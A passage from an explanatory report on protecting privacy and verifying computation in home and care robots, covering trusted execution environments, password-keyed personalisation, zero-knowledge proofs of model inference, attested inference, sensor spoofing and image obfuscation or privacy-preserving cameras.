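DarkneTZ, an earlier system from Mo and colleagues, can protect only consecutive layers. To stop both image reconstruction and membership inference on LeNet-5, it must protect four of the five layers. GradSec protects only the second and fifth, cutting training time by 8% and the size of the protected part by 30% compared with DarkneTZ. To hide private properties, GradSec protects two layers at a time and changes which two between rounds, cutting training time by 57%. These savings don't measure how much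 slower GradSec is than unprotected training.

The method doesn't scale to a VLA. At 16 bytes per trained weight, 4 MB holds 250,000 weights. The π0.5 adapter would need 1.9 GB, which is 24 times Thor's default secure memory, and TrustZone on Thor can't use the GPU. As with inference, an intruder who controls Linux could also copy the camera images before they are used for training.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server has far more memory, so it could combine the updates without showing them to the cloud operator. But if families trust such a server with their updates, they might also trust it with encrypted recordings. The maker could then train centrally inside the TEE and avoid the accuracy loss that Duan and colleagues measured.

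### Keeping preferences from the next user

Federated learning doesn't hide a family's habits from a housemate or a later owner who uses their personalised robot. PRoP, the password system from Christie and colleagues, addresses this problem.

A small network turns the user's key into a list of multipliers, one for each neuron in a chosen layer of the robot's policy. The policy is trained to produce the user's preferred behaviour with the correct key, and the general behaviour if the key is missing, random or almost right. In simulation, one policy could store the preferences of about 16 users before performance began to fall.

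In a study with 12 people, a robot arm assembled sandwiches to each person's order. PRoP matched orders to keys better on average than two alternatives, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant against both. The study's keys had only 32 bits. Someone with a copy of the model who could test a million keys a second could try them all in 72 minutes, though they would still have to recognise which behaviour was personal. The simulations used 128-bit keys. These would prevent such a search if they were random, but a key made from a short password would still be easy to guess.

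PRoP doesn't hide the demonstrations from whoever trains the policy. A family that wanted to keep its preferences from the maker and other users could train the personal part on the robot and never upload it.

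## Can a robot prove what it computed without revealing the data?

A zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) can show that an approved model produced a particular command, without revealing the robot's video or the model's weights. Making one takes too long for a moving robot. In one test, proving what an object detector found in a single image took a server 14.7 hours. A robot can instead record a short fingerprint of each input and output as it works, so that a server can later prove what the robot computed at selected moments.

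Suppose a care robot knocks over a resident, and an insurer asks whether the robot was running the approved model. The care home doesn't want to share video of its residents, nor the maker the model's weights. With a zero-knowledge proof (ZKP), the robot's operator can show, without revealing either, that a model with the approved fingerprint turned images with a recorded fingerprint into the command that moved the arm.

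An insurer allowed to see the model and its data could rerun the model instead of checking a proof. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) timed both approaches on one block of a transformer. Making the proof took 40.9 seconds and checking it took 0.18 seconds, while repeating the calculation took 0.09 seconds.

### Turning a network into a proof

Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, describe a system that converts ordinary neural networks into proofs:

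1. **Commitment.** The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It does the same for the input, the output and the results of each layer.
2. **Rounding.** Proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the system converts every value to a whole number. This lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 76.5% to 76.0%.
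3. **Constraints.** Each layer becomes a set of equations that its input, weights and output must satisfy.
4. **Lookups.** Functions such as ReLU would need many equations. The prover instead shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table, with entries such as (−3, 0) and (2, 2).
5. **Folding.** The system combines the many small proofs into a short one.

The equations are quick to check because the checker can test many at once. Suppose the prover claims that 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 4 = 20. It writes the first factors, the second factors and the products as three lines, which give the first number at x = 0 and the second at x = 1:

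a(x) = 3 + 2x, b(x) = 2 + 2x, c(x) = 6 + 14x

If both products are right, a(x)b(x) − c(x) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so it equals x(x − 1) times another polynomial, here the constant 4. The prover commits to these polynomials before the checker picks a random x, such as 10. At that point, a(x)b(x) − c(x) is 23 × 22 − 146 = 360, and 4x(x − 1) is 4 × 10 × 9 = 360.

If the prover had claimed that 5 × 4 = 21, the left side would be 350 and the check would fail. ZKTorch picks x at random from more than 10⁷⁶ values, and a false claim can pass at only a few of them. One random point is enough to test a million products, just as it is for two. A real system also hides values such as 23 and 22, because they would reveal something about the secret numbers.

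Lookups give exact results for the rounded numbers, whereas the polynomials that replace ReLU in many FHE systems only approximate it. Lookups also save a lot of computation, because without them non-linear functions often account for most of the work of producing a proof, according to *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026). ZKTorch uses a single lookup for GELU, an activation function that the original model file writes as eight arithmetic layers.

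### Image networks

Few proof systems have published times for images as large as a robot needs. Polyhedra, which develops zkPyTorch, tests VGG-16, an older classifier, on 32 by 32 pixel images from CIFAR-10. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives an earlier result for the same network. The last column of the table shows how many images a camera at 30 frames a second would take while the prover works on one.

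| Source | Network and task | Image size | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Camera images meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedra | VGG-16, classification | 32 × 32 | 2.2 s | Not given | Not given | 66 |
| *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* | VGG-16, classification | Not given | 88.3 s | 0.06 s | 341 KB | 2,600 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50, classification | 224 × 224 | 1.7 hours | 63 s | 85 KB | 188,000 |
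| Chen and colleagues | RetinaNet, object detection | 800 × 800 | 14.7 hours | 20 minutes | 99 KB | 1.6 million |

Polyhedra's figure is for one processor core, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the accompanying paper doesn't describe the test set-up. Chen and colleagues used a server with 64 processor threads and 4 TB of memory, about 30 times as much memory as Jetson Thor has. For the two larger images, even checking the proof takes far longer than the 33 ms between camera images.

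### Transformers

Proofs for language models have recently become much faster, partly because some of the new systems use GPUs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one of the new systems, FlashProve, in November. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its test results on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on smaller models. noze reports early results from the company Attestable.

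| Source | System and model | Hardware | Average proving time per token | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gailly and colleagues | DeepProve, GPT-2 | Not given | 0.34 s | 1 to 3.7 s | Not given |
| Gailly and colleagues | DeepProve, Gemma 3 | Not given | 0.70 s | 1 to 3.7 s | Not given |
| noze | Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s | 0.16 to 0.65 s | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |
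| Pogorelec | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | 0.009 s | 17 s | 18.8 MB |

FlashProve's proof size and checking time are for a request of 1,024 tokens, which takes about nine seconds to prove. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. Checking a FlashProve proof takes longer than making it, but it requires only an ordinary processor and can be done without the weights.

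A robot still couldn't make these proofs on board. FlashProve needs 80 GB of GPU memory and about 290 GB of memory on the host computer, while Thor has 128 GB in total. FlashProve also uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Software for smaller computers exists, but so far it has proved runs of only tiny models at useful speeds. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, Benno and colleagues used Jolt Atlas to prove a run of nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, in 14 seconds. EZKL, an older tool, took 237 seconds. Checking the proof took about half a second with Jolt Atlas and 0.34 seconds with EZKL. Helix 02's balance network has 40 times as many parameters as nanoGPT and runs every millisecond.

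The results for language models suggest that image networks could also become much faster to prove. ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications per image, roughly a quarter of what Maverick needs per token, so most of the gap between 1.7 hours and 9 ms must come from differences in hardware and software. The comparison is inexact because image networks produce more intermediate values per multiplication, which the prover must also account for.

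### Commit now, prove later

Since the robot can't make proofs as it moves, it has to preserve enough evidence for a server to make them afterwards. For a robot with a vision-language-action model (VLA), this could work as follows:

1. Before the robot goes on sale, the maker commits to the model's weights, and a safety authority that has tested the model signs the commitment. FlashProve took 39 minutes to prepare the commitment for Maverick, which it has to do only once per model.
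2. At each call of the VLA, the robot computes a fingerprint of the images, joint positions, instruction and resulting action chunk. It mixes in a secret random number so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing.
3. It sends the fingerprint to an independent party straight away and stores the data in encrypted form.
4. After an accident, the insurer chooses which moments it wants proved.
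5. A server decrypts the data for those moments, runs the model again and makes the proofs.
6. The insurer checks the proofs against the signed commitment and the recorded fingerprints.

The robot must transmit the fingerprints immediately, or the operator could invent a harmless set of images after the accident. The insurer must choose which moments the operator proves, because the operator would prefer those in which the robot behaved well.

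The robot does little of this work. An ordinary program running at 1 GB a second can fingerprint the three camera images for one call (0.45 MB) in about half a millisecond. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes. A robot that calls its VLA twice a second would store 54 MB of images a minute, or 26 GB in eight hours.

The server must also prove that the hidden images match the fingerprint, so the choice of fingerprint affects the server's work. SHA-256, a common choice, processes 0.45 MB in about 7,000 steps, each of which shuffles bits and takes many equations to describe. Some fingerprints are designed to be easier to prove, but they take the robot longer to compute.

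The robot normally runs its VLA with floating-point numbers, but the proof may cover a version that uses whole numbers, and rounding can make the two produce slightly different movements. Either the robot has to run the whole-number version too, or the insurer has to accept small differences. Many VLAs, including π0, also start each action chunk from random numbers. The robot has to include these in the fingerprint, or the operator could try different ones until the model produced a safer-looking movement.

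The proof hides the images and the weights from the insurer but not from the server that generates it, so a family that doesn't trust the maker wouldn't want the maker to run that server. The family could require the server to run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Someone who broke into the TEE could see the images but still couldn't forge a proof.

### What would one minute cost?

At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about 24 minutes to prove one minute of π0's operation. That would cost about $1.20 if renting the GPU costs $3 an hour. This rough estimate assumes two calls a second, each processing about 1,300 tokens (about 800 input tokens plus ten passes over 50 actions), or about 156,000 tokens a minute.

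The 120 proofs would total at least 2.3 GB and take more than half an hour to check. Proving only the ten seconds around an accident would take four minutes, and proving a single decision would take 12 seconds.

This estimate could be too high, because π0 has about a fifth as many weights as Maverick uses for each token. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the fingerprints. A developer would have to adapt FlashProve to a VLA before anyone could check the estimate by measurement.

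With the software that Chen and colleagues tested, proving one minute of object detection by RetinaNet at 30 images a second would take their server three years. An insurer could still ask for a proof for only the last image before a collision and receive it the next day.

### Opening part of the calculation

If the auditor may see a small part of the model, the robot can use a much faster method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to every intermediate result of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in 5.8 ms. The auditor can later ask to see the values along one path through the network. Checking those values takes 3.4 MB of data and 12 ms, while a full proof with the zkLLM system took 388 seconds.

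A commitment this fast would add about 5% to GR00T's 119 ms call if it ran at the same speed on the robot's computer. But each answer reveals some weights and intermediate results, and repeated questions would reveal more. The method also relies on assumptions about how neural networks behave, so it protects less against cheating than a full proof does. It might suit a regulator that has signed a confidentiality agreement with the maker, but not a rival company.

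### Letting the hardware sign the result

Attested inference replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from a TEE. In *VECODI* (2026), Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built such a system for microcontrollers with a small version of TrustZone.

The checker sends a random challenge, and the microcontroller captures an image from its camera and runs the network on it. The secure world prevents other software from interfering, then signs a report containing the challenge, the program, the model and the result. The checker can verify the report without seeing the image. Because the signed report includes the challenge, an attacker can't reuse an old one.

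Kiri and colleagues kept the network out of the secure world, whose memory is often only tens of kilobytes. The network runs in ordinary memory that the secure world temporarily locks. This design requires trusting 95.64% less code than earlier TEE designs, and a bug in the network's program can't expose the secure world's keys. The maker can also limit how many times a device runs the model, which makes it harder for a competitor to train an imitation on its answers.

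| | Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Attested inference (VECODI) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | 0.83 ms, or 0.07% |
| Where it runs | On a server | On the device, during inference |
| Models tested | 400 billion parameters | Networks small enough for a microcontroller |
| What the checker must trust | The cryptography and the checking program | The chip, its keys, the secure code and the program that runs the network |
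| If someone opens the device and extracts its keys | They still can't forge a proof | They can forge reports |

The 0.83 ms overhead is a low percentage because inference took about 1.2 seconds on this small processor. That overhead would be trivial for a VLA but would take up most of a 1 ms balance cycle. The approach would also be hard to apply to a VLA on Jetson Thor, whose TEE doesn't cover the GPU.

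Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. After an accident, the robot's operator has physical access to it and may want to hide a mistake, so a zero-knowledge proof is better evidence. For routine checks, such as whether thousands of robots are running the approved obstacle detector, a signature takes much less computation.

A compromised setup or a software mistake can undermine ZKPs. Anyone who knew the secret number used to set up ZKTorch's commitments could forge proofs, so a group generates it jointly, and at least one member must be honest. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve comes with computer-checked proofs of its security, but its developers don't promise that the code matches them exactly.

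### A correct calculation on false images

Neither method shows that the robot's readings were true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) shows how malicious software on a robot's computer can replace camera images and joint readings before ROS 2 encrypts and signs them, so the false readings arrive with valid signatures.

The researchers tested this on a Franka arm that was supposed to pick up and place an object. They ran 100 trials with ROS 2's security features and 100 without. In every trial, the attacker controlled the arm while the operator's screen showed it doing its normal task. The false readings also fooled an AI-based detector 87% of the time. The researchers reported the problem to the ROS 2 developers.

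A robot under this attack would fingerprint the false images, and a server could then produce a valid proof that the approved model had processed them correctly. VECODI would block this attack because its protected program reads the camera directly, but it couldn't detect a printed photograph in front of the lens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for data from websites, where a trusted computer can confirm which site a weather report came from but not whether it is raining.

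The attack also changed the commands on their way to the arm, so a proof of the model's output doesn't show how the arm moved. An insurer would need to compare the robot's log with a record that the robot's software can't alter, such as footage from a camera in the corridor.

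## When is it better to sense or send less?

If a robot can do a task without recording or sending a detail, it should usually leave that detail out. Running an ordinary object detector on the robot adds no delay for privacy. Disguising an image before sending it to a cloud server takes 60 to 200 ms on a small robot computer from 2017, whereas finding objects under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) took 17.5 hours on one processor thread. But methods that sense or send less offer no cryptographic guarantee and don't protect the maker's model, and most fail if an intruder controls the robot's operating system.

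### Work on board and keep little

The simplest approach is for the robot to run its vision model on its own GPU, record the information it needs, such as that a cup is 40 cm ahead, and overwrite the image. Jetson Thor can run GR00T N1.7 in 46 ms with optimised code, so a robot with that computer doesn't need a server for every action.

Deleting images limits what an intruder can steal. Someone who takes over the robot can watch the living room from then on, but can't copy last month's images if the robot didn't keep them. The robot lawnmower described earlier, by contrast, kept its camera images and mapping data.

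Sensing or sending less also leaves the maker with no recordings to train on, and after an accident the operator has no images to prove what the robot computed.

The robot can also limit what it sends to other programs. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* tested this with simulated robots that had to reach a particular object. When the robot sent the object's approximate region instead of its name, an attacker's score for guessing the type of object fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.08, and the robot still succeeded in 99.5% of trials. Simplifying obstacle shapes helped less. It lowered the attacker's score for identifying objects from 0.70 to 0.56 and made the robot's collision checks less accurate.

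More abstract data wasn't always safer. In one set of simulated homes, a map showing only which places connect was easier to match to its home than a map with rescaled coordinates, but in another set it was harder. A robot maker therefore has to test each format against attacks.

### Disguising images for a cloud detector

Cheaper robots may still need a server to detect objects. In *Privacy-Preserving Robotic Perception for Object Detection in Curious Cloud Robotics*, Antonazzi, Alberti and colleagues assume that the server's operator runs the detector correctly but might misuse the images. They put a small network, called an obfuscator, on the robot to turn each image into one that looks like noise to a person. The cloud detector needs no changes.

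The researchers train the obfuscator by passing its output through the detector and adjusting the obfuscator until the detector finds the people in the image. But a detector considers thousands of overlapping boxes that might contain a person, and an obfuscator that has to give the right result for all of them must preserve most of the picture.

Forcing the image through a narrow bottleneck, a layer with few values, is one possible solution, but it greatly reduces detection accuracy. *The Challenge of Domain Shift in Real–World Robotic Vision* (Antonazzi, 2025) reports detection scores on a standard set of photographs of 87 for unaltered images, 76 with a wide bottleneck and at most 24 with a narrow one.

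The researchers kept the wide bottleneck and changed the training. For each person in a training image, they used only a few boxes that matched the person well and a few confident but wrong ones. The obfuscator is then not trained to preserve details that don't affect those boxes. The bottleneck itself hides nothing, since it has 1,024 values for each 16-by-16-pixel block, which contains only 768 colour values.

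The test used about 250 images from a service robot driving through a university building. An attacker's network was trained on pairs of original and disguised images to restore the originals. The last column of the table shows how closely the restored images resembled the originals, with 100 for an identical image.

| Boxes used in training | Detection score | People found | False detections per 100 people | Likeness of restored image |
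|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 96 | 95% | 19 | 100 |
| All | 87 | 86% | 17 | 81 |
| Four right and four wrong per person | 85 | 80% | 11 | 61 |
| Two right and two wrong per person | 83 | 67% | 5 | 54 |
| One right and one wrong per person | 68 | 58% | 8 | 53 |

With two boxes of each kind, the detection score falls by only 13 points, but the detector misses a third of the people instead of 5%. This count is strict, because a person counts as detected only if the detector has high confidence and draws a closely fitting box. Even so, a robot should rely on its own distance sensors to avoid hitting anyone.

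On a Jetson TX2, the obfuscator took 0.2 seconds per image. A version with half as many channels took 0.06 seconds and lost about two points of detection accuracy. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the full version took 2 seconds and the smaller one took 1 second. These times exclude network and server time. The smaller version on the TX2 would fit easily within the 380 ms that action chunks leave free, but nobody appears to have tried the method with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which needs much more visual information than where people are.

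The detector takes about a second on the TX2. Thor is far more powerful and could probably run it quickly enough on board. That would protect the images better than disguising them, and it would also keep the results private. With the obfuscator, the server's operator still learns how many people are in the room and where they are, and so can tell when nobody is home.

A robot can instead blur only certain objects. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) presents a system that follows rules such as never showing a face. A detector checks each image, and the system blurs whatever would break a rule, but a face the detector misses stays fully visible. In one demonstration, the calculated probability of obeying the rules throughout was 0.81, leaving up to a 19% chance of at least one failure.

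### Can an attacker restore the picture?

Attackers can often undo ordinary blurring if they know exactly how the software did it. The attack in *Privacy Blur* (2025) searches for an image that matches the published one when blurred the same way. Some software uses approximations that make this harder. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) reports that attackers may also be able to recover the original positions of disguised points on a three-dimensional map. It studies simple image alterations that let a robot, such as a cleaning robot, find its position through a cloud service, and describes them as private only to some degree.

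The obfuscator's results are also weaker evidence than they look. The likeness score doesn't measure whether someone could recognise a person in the restored image. Antonazzi tried a second attacker that focused on restoring edges, and its scores were within one point of the first's, but neither attacker used a modern image generator.

*DRAG* (2025) uses such a generator to rebuild pictures from the intermediate results that a robot would send if it shared a vision model with a server. The generator is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. For an early layer, the likeness score was 97 out of 100, although the diffusion model had learned only from pictures of bedrooms. The attack also worked against two defences at their weaker settings. Early layers preserve most of an image, so the attack may not do as well against the obfuscator, but a robot maker should still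 test the obfuscator against a diffusion model before relying on it.

Better generators can't recover information that has been lost. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 3 and 5. If a camera records both their sum (8) and the first plus twice the second (13), anyone who knows the formulas can work out both values. If it records only the sum, the values could also be 4 and 4. A generator can pick the most likely pair, but it might guess wrong, so a face it reconstructs might look convincing but belong to the wrong person.

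### Cameras that discard detail

A camera can remove information before any software can access it. Taras and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for Inherently Privacy-Preserving Vision in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, propose doing part of the processing in the lens and analogue electronics, so that the robot never has a digital image that an intruder could copy. The camera would output only what its task needs.

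The team demonstrated this in simulation for localisation, in which a robot works out where it is, and got results similar to those of SIFT, a standard method for matching images, but didn't measure latency. Evans (2024), in *Privacy-Protecting Robotic Cameras Scramble Home Footage*, reported that the team still planned to build physical prototypes and had invited other researchers to try to break the design. Localisation would suit a vacuum cleaner, but a robot that loads a dishwasher also has to recognise a wine glass and judge where to hold it, which it can't do if the camera discards the detail it needs.

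A fixed lens can't hide a scene from attackers and also let authorised people recover it later. Lian, Mandal and colleagues explain in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) that anyone who measures how the lens mixes the light can reverse the mixing, as in the example with two sums. If the lens removes the information instead, even authorised people can't recover it.

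Their prototype has a programmable device at the camera's opening that spreads the light in a new, random way for each image. The system stores the device's settings in encrypted form, and someone with the settings for a particular image can restore it.

The researchers tested this on photographs of faces, using a program that judges whether two pictures show the same person. It scored 0.91 on images restored with the correct settings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the settings, a detector could find a face in almost none of the images. On the few successful reconstructions, the program scored 0.67, so some information about identity remained. Attacks based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, again did better than others. Two of them reached 0.58 on a likeness scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.13 for two other attacks and 0.84 with the correct settings.

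A care robot could use such a camera to keep a sealed record for an accident investigation. The robot would need other sensors to navigate, because if it stored the settings for restoring the images, an intruder could copy and use them.

### Choosing where to look

A robot can also avoid looking at private areas. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) points out that a robot that moves closer or zooms in can collect sensitive details unrelated to its task. It recommends controlling where the robot looks, how much of the scene it captures and for how long. For example, a robot could turn its camera away from an open bathroom door and use its distance sensor to steer past.

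In *PANav*, Yu, Kasaei and Cao (2024) tested route planning for a robot carrying sensitive items, such as a classified file, through an office. An ordinary planner finds several possible routes and draws each one on a floor plan. A vision-language model then chooses the most private route. It does this five times, and the robot takes the most frequent choice.

In three buildings, the chosen routes were 47 to 62% longer than the shortest ones. At 1.5 m/s, a trip that is 30 metres by the shortest route would take roughly 10 to 12 seconds longer. The paper doesn't report how long the model takes to choose a route, but the robot can wait for the choice before setting off.

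The privacy benefit is less certain. The paper's risk score fell by 35 to 53%, though the text gives a smaller improvement for one building than the table does. As printed, the formula also assigns the highest risk to points farthest from offices and meeting rooms, which contradicts the stated aim of avoiding busy areas. The score also doesn't measure what the robot's camera records. The test used GPT-4 Turbo, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so the operator had to send OpenAI the building's floor plan to get a more private route.

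### Stolen models and hijacked robots

None of these methods hides the model's weights from a competitor who buys a robot, so a maker that runs the model on board still needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect them.

Software that blurs or disguises images also fails if an intruder controls the operating system, because the intruder can copy each image before the software changes it, or turn off the deletion of old images. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* explicitly assumes that the robot's perception software is trustworthy.

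Removing detail in the optics avoids this problem, and so does giving a TEE control of the camera. *Privadome* (2022), a design for delivery drones, describes how a program in TrustZone's secure world could blur faces before ordinary programs receive the video.

Finding faces inside the TEE could be slow on a Jetson, where even a compressed image classifier took about a second. Lowering the resolution would be much faster because it needs no neural network. Averaging the colour of each 16-by-16-pixel block in one of NEO's images takes about 27 million additions, which a modern processor core can do in tens of milliseconds or less. The programs outside the TEE would then receive only a coarse image.

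Leaving out a sensor doesn't always remove the information it would have collected. Gong and colleagues describe an attack called LidarPhone, which uses a robot vacuum's laser distance sensor as a microphone. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, which slightly changes the laser light they reflect. The attackers could identify spoken digits from those changes.

### Which protections do researchers study?

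Gong and colleagues reviewed 96 papers, up to June 2026, and found that work on privacy protection was sparse and fragmented. Their discussion of technical protections names 11 studies:

- Four use federated learning, for navigation, manipulation, predicting people's movements and mapping.
- Two alter or encrypt images before sending them to a server. One is the obfuscator, and the other encrypts faces for recognition in the cloud.
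- Two make privacy part of the robot's decisions. One is PANav, and the other helps a robot decide whether to repeat something it heard in a conversation.
- The other three cover privacy-preserving cameras, keys that unlock a user's personal preferences, and private communication between robots.

The descriptions of these studies don't mention TEEs, secure multi-party computation, differential privacy or zero-knowledge proofs. This is partly because the survey excludes much of the work on encrypted motor control and on private computation between robots. But it also suggests that few researchers have tried these techniques on robots that use large models.

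Gong and colleagues also found no shared benchmark for comparing defences, and few studies measuring how much a defence reduced the robot's normal performance. Most privacy protections cover a single part of the robot, so a maker could disguise every camera image and still expose the home through an uploaded map.
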